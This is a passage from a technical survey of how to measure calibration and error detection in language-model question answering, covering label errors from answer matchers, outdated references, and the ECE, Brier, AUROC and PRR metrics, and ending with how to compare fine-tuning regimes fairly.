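Later judges agree better with people. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic and human marks on 1,288 answers from eight models. Average correlation with the human marks was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best judge, Qwen 2.5 72B. The study found no sign that judges favored their own answers. However, the best judge's correlation ranged from 0.72 to 0.95 depending on which model wrote the answers, so even a good judge may be more reliable for one model than for another.

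Studies of marking often report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. If 70% of the answers are right, a program that accepts every answer agrees with the truth 70% of the time but has a kappa of 0. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges on 1,994 items, each marked by three people. The average kappa between two people was 0.801, and half of the judges reached the study's top tier for agreement with people, so the choice of judge needs checking too.

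*The Illusion of Progress* compares ROUGE-L with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Three people marked 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. Both methods caught 96% of the answers that people considered wrong. But only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L marked wrong were wrong according to people, compared with 74% for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers chose answers on which the two methods tended to disagree, so these figures show how ROUGE-L fails but don't measure how often it fails on ordinary answers.

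### Faults in the reference answers

Even a perfect comparison can mislabel an answer if the reference answers are wrong or incomplete. NQ-Open gives "K'iche'", a Maya people, as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, when the answer should be "Mestizos". Ho's team started with 200 questions from four reading-comprehension datasets and dropped 39 because their reference answers were wrong. Other reference lists leave out good answers. The Postal Service is a good answer to a question asking for an example of a government monopoly in the United States, but it isn't on NQ-Open's list.

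Some reference answers were right once but are now out of date. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked up current answers to time-sensitive questions in five datasets. Of the time-sensitive questions, 24% in Natural Questions and 37% in TriviaQA had outdated reference answers by July 2025. The lookup was right about 90% of the time. One dataset from 2023 still lists China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers India gets no credit.

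On the time-sensitive Natural Questions items, the outdated references penalized up-to-date answers from Llama-3.2-3B in 9.5% of cases and from GPT-4o-mini in 24.1%. A base model and its fine-tuned version share most of their knowledge, so this effect may cancel out in a comparison between them. That is less likely if the fine-tuning data comes from the same old dataset, because training could then push the model back towards outdated answers.

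Many questions don't have a single clear answer. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, used a language model to find questions that can't be interpreted without more context. It flagged 16% of a TriviaQA sample and 53% of FRAMES, a set of multi-step questions. These shares are rough because the model was only 71% to 77% accurate on questions with known labels. The question in the paper's title doesn't specify the championship, the year or what "richest" means. Its reference answer is Manchester City, but GPT-4o answered Leicester City.

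The team then had a language model rewrite the flagged questions to make them specific, and GPT-4o's F1 score on Natural Questions rose from 37.0% to 57.3%. The rewriting model had access to the reference answers, so the gain is an upper limit on how much of the problem comes from unclear questions.

Ambiguity can hide poor calibration as well as create the appearance of it. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) discusses a question about what it's called when you mix up the letters of a word, for which both "dyslexia" and "anagram" are acceptable answers. Suppose a model gives each answer half the time, so its confidence in each is 50%. If the reference list has only "anagram", the model is right half the time and looks perfectly calibrated. If the list has both, the model is always right and looks underconfident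 by 50 percentage points.

Staliūnaitė's team found that uncertainty scores predict errors better on unambiguous questions than on ambiguous ones, where error rates were similar whether semantic entropy was high or low. Using information about ambiguity improved error prediction, even for models tuned to give more varied answers.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, argue that the spread of a model's answers can't measure its lack of knowledge when a question has several right answers. An even split among three options may reflect accurate information that all three are right, or a lack of information about which one is. The answers alone can't distinguish these cases.

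To test this, the researchers estimated how often each right answer should appear by counting how often Wikipedia mentions the corresponding fact. For example, the three parts of the fire triangle, heat, fuel and oxygen, had estimated shares of 35%, 36% and 29%. They then checked whether semantic entropy was higher on questions where the model's answer shares were further from the estimated ones, using a version of AUROC in which 0.5 is again chance. Across six models, this AUROC was 0.73 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, where they assumed a single right answer, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on one dataset with several right answers per question and 0.57 to 0.67 on another.

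This is a demanding test. A model that always answers "heat" is never wrong, but it counts as badly mistaken because it never answers "fuel" or "oxygen". The result matters most if the model needs to reproduce the whole range of right answers. The findings of Staliūnaitė's team are more relevant if you only need to know whether one answer is acceptable.

### How label errors distort calibration and discrimination

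Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions and has 70% confidence in every answer, so it is perfectly calibrated. A matcher rejects 10% of the right answers and accepts 2% of the wrong ones. If $A$ is the true accuracy, $r$ the false rejection rate and $s$ the false acceptance rate, the measured accuracy is

$$m = A(1 - r) + (1 - A)s = 0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.02 = 0.636.$$

The model looks overconfident by 6.4 points. If fine-tuning then shortens its answers and changes nothing else, the answers become easier to match and false rejections fall to 2%. Measured accuracy rises to 69.2%, and the apparent overconfidence shrinks to 0.8 points. A paper could report that fine-tuning removed almost all of the miscalibration, even though the model was already calibrated before fine-tuning.

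The error can also hide real miscalibration. With the original matcher, a model that is right 70% of the time but has a confidence of 63.6% would look perfectly calibrated. If the matcher's error rates are the same at every confidence level, a perfectly calibrated model would look most overconfident on its most confident answers, by 8.8 points at 90% confidence compared with only 0.4 at 20%.

Label errors also affect AUROC. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) works out the effect of random errors, where whether a label is mistaken is unrelated to the uncertainty score, both among the right answers and among the wrong ones.

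Let $a$ be the share of answers marked right that are really wrong, and $b$ the share of answers marked wrong that are really right. Measured AUROC compares a random answer marked right with a random answer marked wrong. There are three possibilities:

- Both labels are correct, with probability $(1-a)(1-b)$. The wrong answer then has the higher uncertainty with a probability equal to the true AUROC.
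- Both labels are mistaken, with probability $ab$. The order is then reversed, so the probability is 1 minus the true AUROC.
- Exactly one label is mistaken. The two answers are then both right or both wrong, and the order is a coin toss.

Adding these up and simplifying gives

$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (1 - a - b)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5).$$

In the example, 63.6% of answers get the label "right" and 36.4% the label "wrong". Before fine-tuning, $a$ is 0.6/63.6, or 0.01, and $b$ is 7/36.4, or 0.19. If an uncertainty score for these answers has a true AUROC of 0.80 both before and after fine-tuning, the results are:

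| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Right answers rejected | 10% | 2% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 2% | 2% |
| Measured accuracy | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Apparent overconfidence | 6.4 points | 0.8 points |
| True AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Measured AUROC | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Random label errors shrink the gap between AUROC and 0.5 by the same factor for every score computed on the same set of answers, so with enough data the best score still ranks first. But two training regimes produce two sets of answers, with different values of $a$ and $b$, so even random errors can create an apparent difference between regimes.

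The distortion is also larger for more accurate models. If a model is right 95% of the time and the matcher rejects 10% of the right answers, about two thirds of the answers marked wrong are actually right. A true AUROC of 0.80 is then measured as 0.60. This is a particular concern on SQuAD, where models given the passage often reach that accuracy.

### When the label and the score share a bias

Label errors are harder to handle when they correlate with the uncertainty score. Santilli's team focuses on answer length, which affects both. Long answers have a low sequence probability, so they look uncertain, and ROUGE-L often marks them wrong even when they are correct. Correct long answers therefore tend to get both high uncertainty and the label "wrong", which wrongly counts as a success for the uncertainty score.

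A matcher that wrongly rejects long answers can make length look like a useful uncertainty score. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones are long. Length then has a true AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. Now suppose the matcher rejects 40% of the long right answers and makes no other mistakes. It marks 44 answers wrong, 29 of them long, and 56 right, 21 of them long. The measured AUROC of length rises to 0.64. If the same 14 false rejections had fallen on right answers at random, it would have stayed at 0.50.

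Measured AUROC generally goes up if correct answers are more likely to be marked wrong when their uncertainty is high, or if wrong answers are more likely to be marked right when their uncertainty is low. It goes down if these relationships are reversed. The size of the change depends on the uncertainty score, so a worse score can rank above a better one, and collecting more data doesn't correct this.

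To see whether this happens in practice, the team tested seven labelling methods with eight uncertainty scores, four models of about 7 billion parameters and four datasets (TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions). The seven methods were:

- three measures of word overlap: ROUGE-L, ROUGE-1 and the F1 score that comes with SQuAD;
- two measures of similarity between embeddings: BERTScore and SentenceBERT;
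- AlignScore, a small model trained to check whether two texts agree;
- Qwen2.5-72B as a judge.

The uncertainty scores included sequence probability, perplexity (the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities), token entropy, semantic entropy, and probes (small classifiers trained on the model's internal activations). The models had to answer in one brief but complete sentence.

Changing only the labelling method changed the ranking of the uncertainty scores. Sequence probability, perplexity and the probes moved the most. As a check, the team used the number of tokens or characters in the answer as an uncertainty score. These counts did about as well as the methods designed to measure uncertainty when the labels came from word overlap or embeddings, but came last when the labels came from AlignScore or the judge.

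The team then had four people mark each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The judge and AlignScore agreed best with the human marks, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1, which requires every word of the reference answer to appear in order. The more common ROUGE-L F1 score depended heavily on answer length, and the threshold that best matched the human marks differed between datasets. AlignScore separated right from wrong answers at any length.

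The human markers had instructions to ignore their own knowledge and decide only whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer. The results therefore show which methods compare answers well, but can't reveal faults in the references.

*The Illusion of Progress* found the same problem independently. For Mistral's answers to NQ-Open with a plain prompt, answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.93 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.63 with the judge's labels. Switching from ROUGE-L to the judge also lowered the AUROC of perplexity from 0.85 to 0.58 and that of semantic entropy from 0.84 to 0.73. The bias was much smaller when the answers were short. For Llama with five examples in the prompt, the average AUROC of answer length was 0.69 with ROUGE-L and 0.67 with the judge. Length does seem to carry some information about correctness, since wrong answers tended to be longer in this study even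 by the judge's labels.

The two-stage rule could produce a similar bias in semantic entropy. Extra details can split the sampled answers into more groups, which raises the entropy. They can also prevent the reference answer from entailing the answer being marked. A model that often adds details would then have high entropy and the label "wrong" on many questions it answered correctly. Fine-tuning on short reference answers would reduce both effects, while fine-tuning on varied wordings might increase them. A change in AUROC after either kind of training could therefore come partly from the model's style.

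Santilli and colleagues recommend using a language model as the judge, after checking it against human marks. They warn against using the same model to judge answers and to score uncertainty, because its mistakes could then affect both. Other factors that influence both the marks and the uncertainty scores are harder to spot than length. Rare words, for instance, can raise a model's uncertainty and reduce the overlap with the reference answer.

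### Checking the labels in every training regime

*ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, is a good example of how to check labels. People marked 3,313 list items from three language models, and the benchmark's judge agreed with them on 92.8% (a kappa of 0.793). When each model was checked separately, the judge's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.95 or above and were slightly too low for all three. Measured differences between those models are therefore less likely to be artifacts of the marking.

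The same kind of check works for training regimes:

1. Fix the labelling method, including any threshold or judge prompt, before looking at the results, and use it for every regime.
2. Draw a random sample of questions and collect each regime's answers to them. Choosing answers on which two labelling methods disagree is useful for finding types of error, but doesn't give their rates.
3. Have at least two people mark the answers without knowing which regime produced them. Let them look up facts, so that they can catch wrong, outdated and incomplete reference answers.
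4. Report the false rejection rate $r$ and the false acceptance rate $s$ for each regime. Break them down by answer length and by uncertainty score to look for a shared bias.
5. If the rates differ between regimes, correct the measured accuracy $m$ with $A = (m - s)/(1 - r - s)$, or switch to a better labelling method and repeat the check. In the example above, the correction gives (0.636 − 0.02)/0.88, which is the true 70%. Correcting a calibration error that averages over several confidence levels requires the rates at each level.

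The sample has to be large enough to detect a difference that matters. If 200 marked answers include 140 right ones and the program rejects 14 of those, the estimated false rejection rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 16%. A sample of this size is enough to distinguish that rate from 2% in another regime, but not from 8%. Estimating the rate to within 2 points would take about 860 right answers per regime.

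## Measuring calibration and telling right answers from wrong ones

Once every answer has a confidence score and a correctness label, we can compare the two. For example, suppose a model gives 50 of its 100 answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other 50 a confidence of 0.6. If 35 of the first group and 25 of the second are right, its overall accuracy is 60%. This example assumes that the labels are correct.

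### Gaps between confidence and accuracy

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. Researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and draw one point per bin. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. The hundred answers give two points, (0.9, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.5), and both lie below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident at both levels.

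*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) recommends placing each point at the bin's average confidence, because the midpoint can mislead when the answers bunch at one end of the bin. Its example also has error bars, which would be useful here because the standard error of an accuracy of 25 out of 50 is about 7 points, so the 10-point gap in the lower group could easily be due to chance.

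Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ answers, with accuracy $\text{acc}_b$ and average confidence $\text{conf}_b$, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n} \left| \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \right|.$$

For the hundred answers, this is half of 0.2 plus half of 0.1, or 0.15.

Root-mean-square calibration error squares the gaps before averaging them and takes the square root at the end:

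$$\text{RMSCE} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n} \left( \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \right)^2}.$$

The root-mean-square error for the hundred answers is 0.158. Squaring gives large gaps more weight. A model with a gap of 0.3 on half its answers and no gap on the rest also has an ECE of 0.15, but its root-mean-square error is 0.212.

Neither number shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. To tell, a reader needs the diagram, or at least average confidence minus accuracy (here 0.75 − 0.60).

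Nor does a low ECE require any discrimination. A constant confidence of 0.6 for all hundred answers would have an ECE of 0.

### How bins and small samples bias ECE

Bins that are too wide hide miscalibration. Suppose a model gives fifty answers a confidence of 0.69 and gets 60% of them right, and gives fifty others 0.71 and gets 80% right. A bin covering both groups has an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 70%, so ECE is 0. If a bin boundary at 0.70 separates the groups, ECE is 0.09 for the same answers. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) notes that the binned root-mean-square error can't exceed the true one, also because merging groups lets opposite gaps cancel.

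That result assumes unlimited data. A finite sample also biases the measured ECE upward, because chance moves each bin's accuracy away from its true value and the absolute value counts every such deviation as error. For example, suppose a perfectly calibrated model's confidences all lie very close to 0.7, and its answers are sorted into ten bins of equal size. The true ECE is 0, but the measured ECE averages about 0.11 with 100 answers, 0.04 with 1,000 and 0.01 with 10,000.

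The two biases shift the estimate in opposite directions, and either can be larger. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations that binned ECE can overestimate or underestimate the true error, and that adding bins doesn't always help.

Theory gives some guidance on how many bins to use. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the number of bins has to grow more slowly than the number of answers if the bias is to vanish. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives a limit on the average bias for $B$ bins of equal width and $n$ answers:

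$$\text{bias} \le \frac{1 + L}{B} + \sqrt{\frac{2B \log 2}{n}},$$

where $L$ limits how fast accuracy can change as confidence changes. The first term comes from the width of the bins and the second from the small number of answers in each. The best $B$ grows as the cube root of $n$, and the limit on the bias then shrinks at the same rate, so a thousand times as many answers would justify ten times as many bins and cut the limit to a tenth.

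The limit on the bias is too loose to use as an error bar. With $L = 1$ and 1,000 answers, it is lowest at about 23 bins, where it guarantees only that the bias is below 0.27. Most of the differences between models that researchers want to measure are smaller than that.

The upward bias can distort a comparison between training regimes even when both use the same questions and the same bins. A model that repeats itself puts most of its answers in the top bin, where chance has little effect on the total. If training spreads its confidence over ten bins, each bin holds fewer answers and the noise from all ten bins adds up. The model's measured ECE can therefore be higher after training even if it is perfectly calibrated both before and after.

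Agreement scores avoid some of these problems, though not the problem of small samples. With ten samples, a group's share can only be 0.1, 0.2 and so on, so each value can have its own bin and no bin mixes answers with different confidences.

SmoothECE avoids bin boundaries altogether. For each answer, take the residual $C_i - S_i$, which is the correctness label (1 or 0) minus the confidence. Place it at $S_i$ on the confidence scale, spread it out with a bell-shaped curve $K_\sigma$ of width $\sigma$, add up the curves, and measure the area between the total and zero:

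$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left| \frac{1}{n} \sum_i K_\sigma(t, S_i)\,(C_i - S_i) \right| dt.$$

*V-ECE* (2026) computes this on a grid of 1,024 points and reflects the curves at 0 and 1 to keep them within that range. For the hundred answers, SmoothECE is 0.15, the same as ECE, because both gaps have the same sign and can't cancel. For the answers at 0.69 and 0.71, it is about 0.014 when $\sigma$ is 0.05, because the residuals have opposite signs and are close enough together to mostly cancel. Shifting all the confidences slightly would barely change the result.

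The standard version sets the width automatically, in proportion to the calibration error. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* fixes it at 0.05, which makes the results easier to compare with ordinary ECE that uses bins 0.05 wide. Fixing the width slightly weakens the guarantee. Roughly speaking, the smallest average change to the confidences that would make them perfectly calibrated is at most the measured value plus 0.05.

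Smoothing doesn't fix the problem of the constant predictor. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) points out that a model can get a good SmoothECE by always predicting the overall rate.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i (S_i - C_i)^2.$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. At 0.6, the figures are 0.16 and 0.36. The average over the hundred answers is 0.255.

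The score rewards honest probabilities. If an answer has a true chance $p$ of being right and the model gives it confidence $t$, the expected score is

$$p(1-t)^2 + (1-p)t^2 = p(1-p) + (t-p)^2,$$

which is lowest when $t = p$. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

When many answers share the same confidence, the Brier score splits into three parts. Write $\bar{C}$ for overall accuracy, and let each bin hold answers with exactly the same confidence:

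$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\text{acc}_b - \bar{C})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{C}(1 - \bar{C})}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Reliability is the square of the root-mean-square calibration error, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies differ from the overall accuracy, so higher is better. The last part depends only on the share of answers that are right. For the hundred answers, the sum is 0.025 − 0.010 + 0.240 = 0.255.

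If the answers stay the same but the confidences change from 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.5, reliability falls to 0, resolution stays at 0.010, and the Brier score falls to 0.23. A constant confidence of 0.6 also has a reliability of 0, but its resolution is 0, so its Brier score is 0.24. The Brier score therefore separates the informative confidences of 0.7 and 0.5 from the constant, which ECE can't do. But it also ranks the constant ahead of the original confidences of 0.9 and 0.6. Those contain information about which answers are right, but their miscalibration raises the Brier score more than that information lowers it.

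Lane warns that the three-part split is useful only when confidences repeat. If every answer has a different confidence, resolution and uncertainty cancel and reliability equals the whole score. The Brier score also changes with accuracy. If training raised accuracy from 60% to 90% and the model always gave its overall accuracy as its confidence, the score would fall from 0.24 to 0.09 even though the model got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

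### Measures that depend only on ranking

AUROC compares every wrong answer with every right one. If $U$ is an uncertainty score (1 minus confidence will do), then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(U_{\text{wrong}} > U_{\text{right}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(U_{\text{wrong}} = U_{\text{right}}).$$

Of the hundred answers, 60 are right and 40 are wrong, which makes 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The wrong answer has the lower confidence in 875 pairs and the higher confidence in 375, and the other 1,150 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives 1,450/2,400, or 0.604. Counting ties as failures would give 0.36, so the treatment of ties matters when a model uses only a few confidence values.

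The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) measures how much the answers improve as a system refuses the most uncertain ones. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026) sets out the calculation:

1. Sort the answers from least to most uncertain.
2. For each share $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, remove that share of answers from the uncertain end and compute the average quality of the rest. With right-or-wrong labels, quality is accuracy.
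3. Find the area $A$ under the resulting curve.
4. Compare it with the areas for random refusal and for an oracle that refuses the worst answers first:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{random}}}.$$

A PRR of 1 matches the oracle, 0 matches random refusal, and a negative value means that refusing the answers marked as uncertain lowers accuracy on the rest. For the hundred answers, refusing the lower-scoring half gradually raises accuracy from 60% to 70%. Accuracy then stays at 70% because the scores don't distinguish the remaining answers. The oracle reaches 100% after refusing 40 answers. The areas under the accuracy curves are 0.669 for the score, 0.600 for random refusal and 0.906 for the oracle, so PRR is 0.23.

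Some studies stop the curve earlier. *ReDAct* (2026), a paper on when language-model agents should defer, counts only refusal rates up to 50%, because extreme refusal can make quality look artificially high. With this cutoff, the PRR of the hundred answers falls to 0.18, so PRRs computed with and without it aren't comparable.

PRR also works when answer quality is a matter of degree, as when it is measured by word overlap. Because PRR compares the score with random refusal and an oracle on the same answers, it depends less on accuracy than many other measures of selective answering. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, uses PRR for that reason.

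The miss rate at a fixed pass rate looks at a single cut-off. Set a threshold $\tau$ so that 80% of right answers pass, and count the wrong answers that pass with them:

$$\text{miss rate} = \Pr(U \le \tau \mid \text{wrong}), \quad \text{where } \Pr(U \le \tau \mid \text{right}) = 0.8.$$

In the example, 48 of the 60 right answers have to pass, which takes all 35 from the upper group and 13 of the 25 from the lower one. If the answers that pass from the lower group are picked at random, about 13 of its wrong answers pass too, along with 15 from the upper group. The miss rate is then about 70% (28 of the 40 wrong answers), compared with 80% for a score unrelated to correctness.

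| Confidence scores | ECE | Root-mean-square error | Brier score | AUROC | PRR | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.158 | 0.255 | 0.604 | 0.23 | 70% |
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.230 | 0.604 | 0.23 | 70% |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.5 | 0 | 80% |

These measures can disagree sharply. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 uncertainty scores on answers to TriviaQA from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Eccentricity, which measures how far the sampled answers lie from their common center, had the best ECE (0.41) and Brier score (0.33) but the worst AUROC (0.37), which is worse than guessing. The model got most of the questions wrong, which favors any method that tends to give low confidence when scored by ECE or Brier score, regardless of which answers receive it.

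### What a uniform rise in entropy does

Training that makes a model's answers more varied can change calibration without changing discrimination at all. Suppose the confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 come from semantic entropy, through the formula $e^{-\text{entropy}}$, and training adds the same amount of entropy to every question:

| Entropy added | Confidence scores | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.604 |
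| 0.25 nats | 0.70 and 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.604 |
| 0.50 nats | 0.55 and 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.604 |

The first step almost removes the overconfidence, and the second replaces it with underconfidence of about the same size. Neither step changes how the questions rank by score, so the scores are no better or worse at identifying errors. To raise AUROC, training has to increase entropy more on wrong answers than on right ones. Li and colleagues report that their diversity-oriented fine-tuning raises entropy overall, but more on wrong answers. The overall rise affects calibration, but only the extra rise on wrong answers can improve discrimination.

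Real changes won't be perfectly uniform, partly because entropy can't rise any further on questions where every sampled answer is already different.

Calibration and discrimination can also move in opposite directions. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with a correctness reward and computed its confidence from semantic entropy with the same formula. Averaged over four datasets, ECE got slightly worse, from 0.173 to 0.186, while AUROC improved from 0.747 to 0.767.

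A fine-tuning experiment separates the two properties more cleanly. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to state a confidence with each answer. To create the training examples, they sampled ten answers per question and calculated consistency, the share that matched the most common answer. They then replaced each consistency value with the accuracy they observed at that value. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, a consistency of 0.8 might become a target of only 0.35. They also trained a second version that used raw consistency as the target.

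| Dataset | ECE: untrained, raw, mapped | AUROC: untrained, raw, mapped |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.61, 0.31, 0.05 | 0.52, 0.65, 0.68 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.75, 0.37, 0.04 | 0.53, 0.79, 0.76 |
| TriviaQA | 0.41, 0.23, 0.08 | 0.75, 0.85, 0.83 |

Across the test sets, mapping consistency to accuracy lowered ECE by 0.27 and changed AUROC by −0.01, with a 95% interval of −0.03 to 0.01. Nearly all of the gain in discrimination came from teaching the model to report its consistency. The mapping then corrected the scale, much as changing 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.5 did for the hundred answers. Unlike in that example, the ranking could have changed here, because the experiment compares two separately trained models.

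The absolute ECE values depend on how the team chose the questions. They removed many questions with unanimous answers from both the training and the test sets, which lowered accuracy. A test on the original mix could give different values for both the untrained and trained models.

### What papers mean by "calibration"

Yu and colleagues use "calibrated" for what ECE measures and "discriminative" for what AUROC measures. A low ECE over enough answers is evidence that people can read the score as a probability, at least on average and for questions like those in the test, but not that they can use it to find the errors.

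*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), a study of supervised fine-tuning, defines calibration as PRR. Avoiding ECE was reasonable, since two of the study's three tasks score outputs by quality rather than as right or wrong. But PRR depends only on how confidence ranks the outputs, so a model could become badly overconfident without any change in PRR. The paper reports that fine-tuning made calibration worse in about half of its comparisons, which means that confidence ranked the outputs less well in those cases.

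That study may also have used entropy with the wrong sign. For BART, a small older model, fine-tuning on SQuAD changed PRR by +0.626 for average token probability and by −0.638 for average token entropy. Entropy falls as probability rises, so using it as a confidence score without reversing its sign would be expected to produce nearly opposite changes like these. Most of the results show the same pattern. If so, many of the reported losses are really gains, and we can learn little about fine-tuning from the even split between better and worse results.

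The paper also tests whether confidence can identify right answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. It rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0% and the highest 100%, intending to show users the estimated chance that an answer is right. But the rescaled scores aren't probabilities. For the hundred answers, rescaling would change 0.6 to 0 and 0.9 to 1, raising ECE from 0.15 to 0.40. The paper evaluates the rescaled scores by AUROC, which doesn't measure this error, and again describes a fall in AUROC as worse calibration.

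Li and colleagues use "uncertainty calibration" for a comparison at the entropy threshold that 80% of right answers stay below. On SQuAD, that threshold was a token entropy of 1.28 after standard fine-tuning and 1.68 after diversity-oriented fine-tuning. They treat the higher threshold as a reflection of better separation between right and wrong answers, but it isn't evidence of that because it depends only on the right answers. If every answer's entropy rose by 0.4, the threshold would also rise by 0.4 and the same wrong answers would pass. The miss rate, which is the share of wrong answers that pass, does measure separation, but only at one threshold, and it doesn't measure whether confidence matches accuracy.

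If a system kept the old threshold of 1.28 after diversity-oriented fine-tuning, it would flag more than 20% of the right answers, so its operators would have to set a new threshold.

### Choosing a measure for a purpose

Calibration matters most when a system shows users a probability, because someone who reads "90% likely to be right" needs about 90% of such answers to be right. A reliability diagram shows which confidence levels are miscalibrated, and ECE or SmoothECE measures by how much. The Brier score should accompany them, because a system that shows 60% next to every answer is perfectly calibrated if 60% of its answers are right, yet it doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

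The test questions should resemble the ones users will ask. Steyvers and colleagues trained a model on MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and TriviaQA together and tested it on TruthfulQA. AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73 and ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.18, so the model became better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but its stated probabilities became less accurate on this kind of question.

**Refusing the least certain answers.** If a system refuses a fixed share of questions, only the ranking of its answers by confidence matters. PRR summarizes performance over all shares, but accuracy at the planned share is a more direct measure. Refusing the less confident half of the hundred answers raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, whether the confidences are 0.9 and 0.6 or 0.7 and 0.5.

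If the system instead refuses everything below a confidence threshold, the scale matters too. With a threshold of 0.8, it would give the fifty answers marked 0.9, of which 30% are wrong. With the corrected confidences and the same threshold, it would refuse everything.

An operator can limit the error rate among accepted answers by choosing the threshold on labelled data, without converting the scores into probabilities. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, do this for a target error rate $\alpha$. Each accepted wrong answer adds $1 - \alpha$ to a running total, and each accepted right answer subtracts $\alpha$. If the total is zero or less, the error rate is within the target. They choose the most lenient threshold at which this holds with a small safety margin, and require it to hold at every stricter threshold too, so that the choice doesn't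 depend on a chance fluctuation.

With a target of 15%, the system had an error rate of 14.3% on CoQA, where it answered 46.2% of the questions. On MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, it had an error rate of 13.8% and answered 58.7%. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds only in the limit of a large labelled set. The method also can't make up for weak discrimination. Among the hundred answers, even the more confident half has an error rate of 30%, so the only way to meet a 15% target would be to refuse them all.

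**Ranking answers for review.** If people will check answers in order of uncertainty, calibration is irrelevant and AUROC is a sensible default. But AUROC gives equal weight to the whole ranking, and reviewers may only have time for the top of the list. In that case, the number of errors they would find in the time available is more informative. In the example, checking the fifty less confident answers would uncover 25 of the 40 errors, compared with 20 for fifty answers chosen at random.

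## Setting up a fair comparison between training regimes

To find out how a kind of training affects calibration and discrimination, researchers measure both before and after it. They can attribute the difference to the training only if nothing else changed. In practice, the prompt, the length of training, the style of the answers and the set of questions the model gets right can also change.

### Three versions of one model

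A sound comparison starts from one checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights, and measures three versions of it:

1. the checkpoint with no further training, as the untrained control;
2. the checkpoint after standard SFT, with one reference answer per question;
3. the checkpoint after the regime under test, such as fine-tuning on several wordings of each answer.

The comparison includes a standard SFT control because any fine-tuning on a question-answering dataset teaches the model the dataset's format and topics. Without this control, a researcher can't separate the effect of varied wordings from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

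Li and colleagues include all three versions. Their "baseline" checkpoints are already instruction-tuned, so their study measures the effect of further fine-tuning on models that have already had post-training.

Both fine-tuned versions should see the same questions and receive the same number of weight updates. Suppose the varied regime has nine answer wordings for each of 1,000 questions, while the control has one reference answer for each. Over four epochs (passes through the data), with eight examples per update, the varied regime gets 4,500 updates and the control only 500. Giving the control 9,000 different questions would equalize the updates but teach it more facts. Repeating each reference answer nine times per epoch equalizes the updates while keeping the questions the same. Because this repetition may make the control assign unusually high probability to one exact string, a second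 control with the ordinary 500 updates is worth adding if the budget allows.

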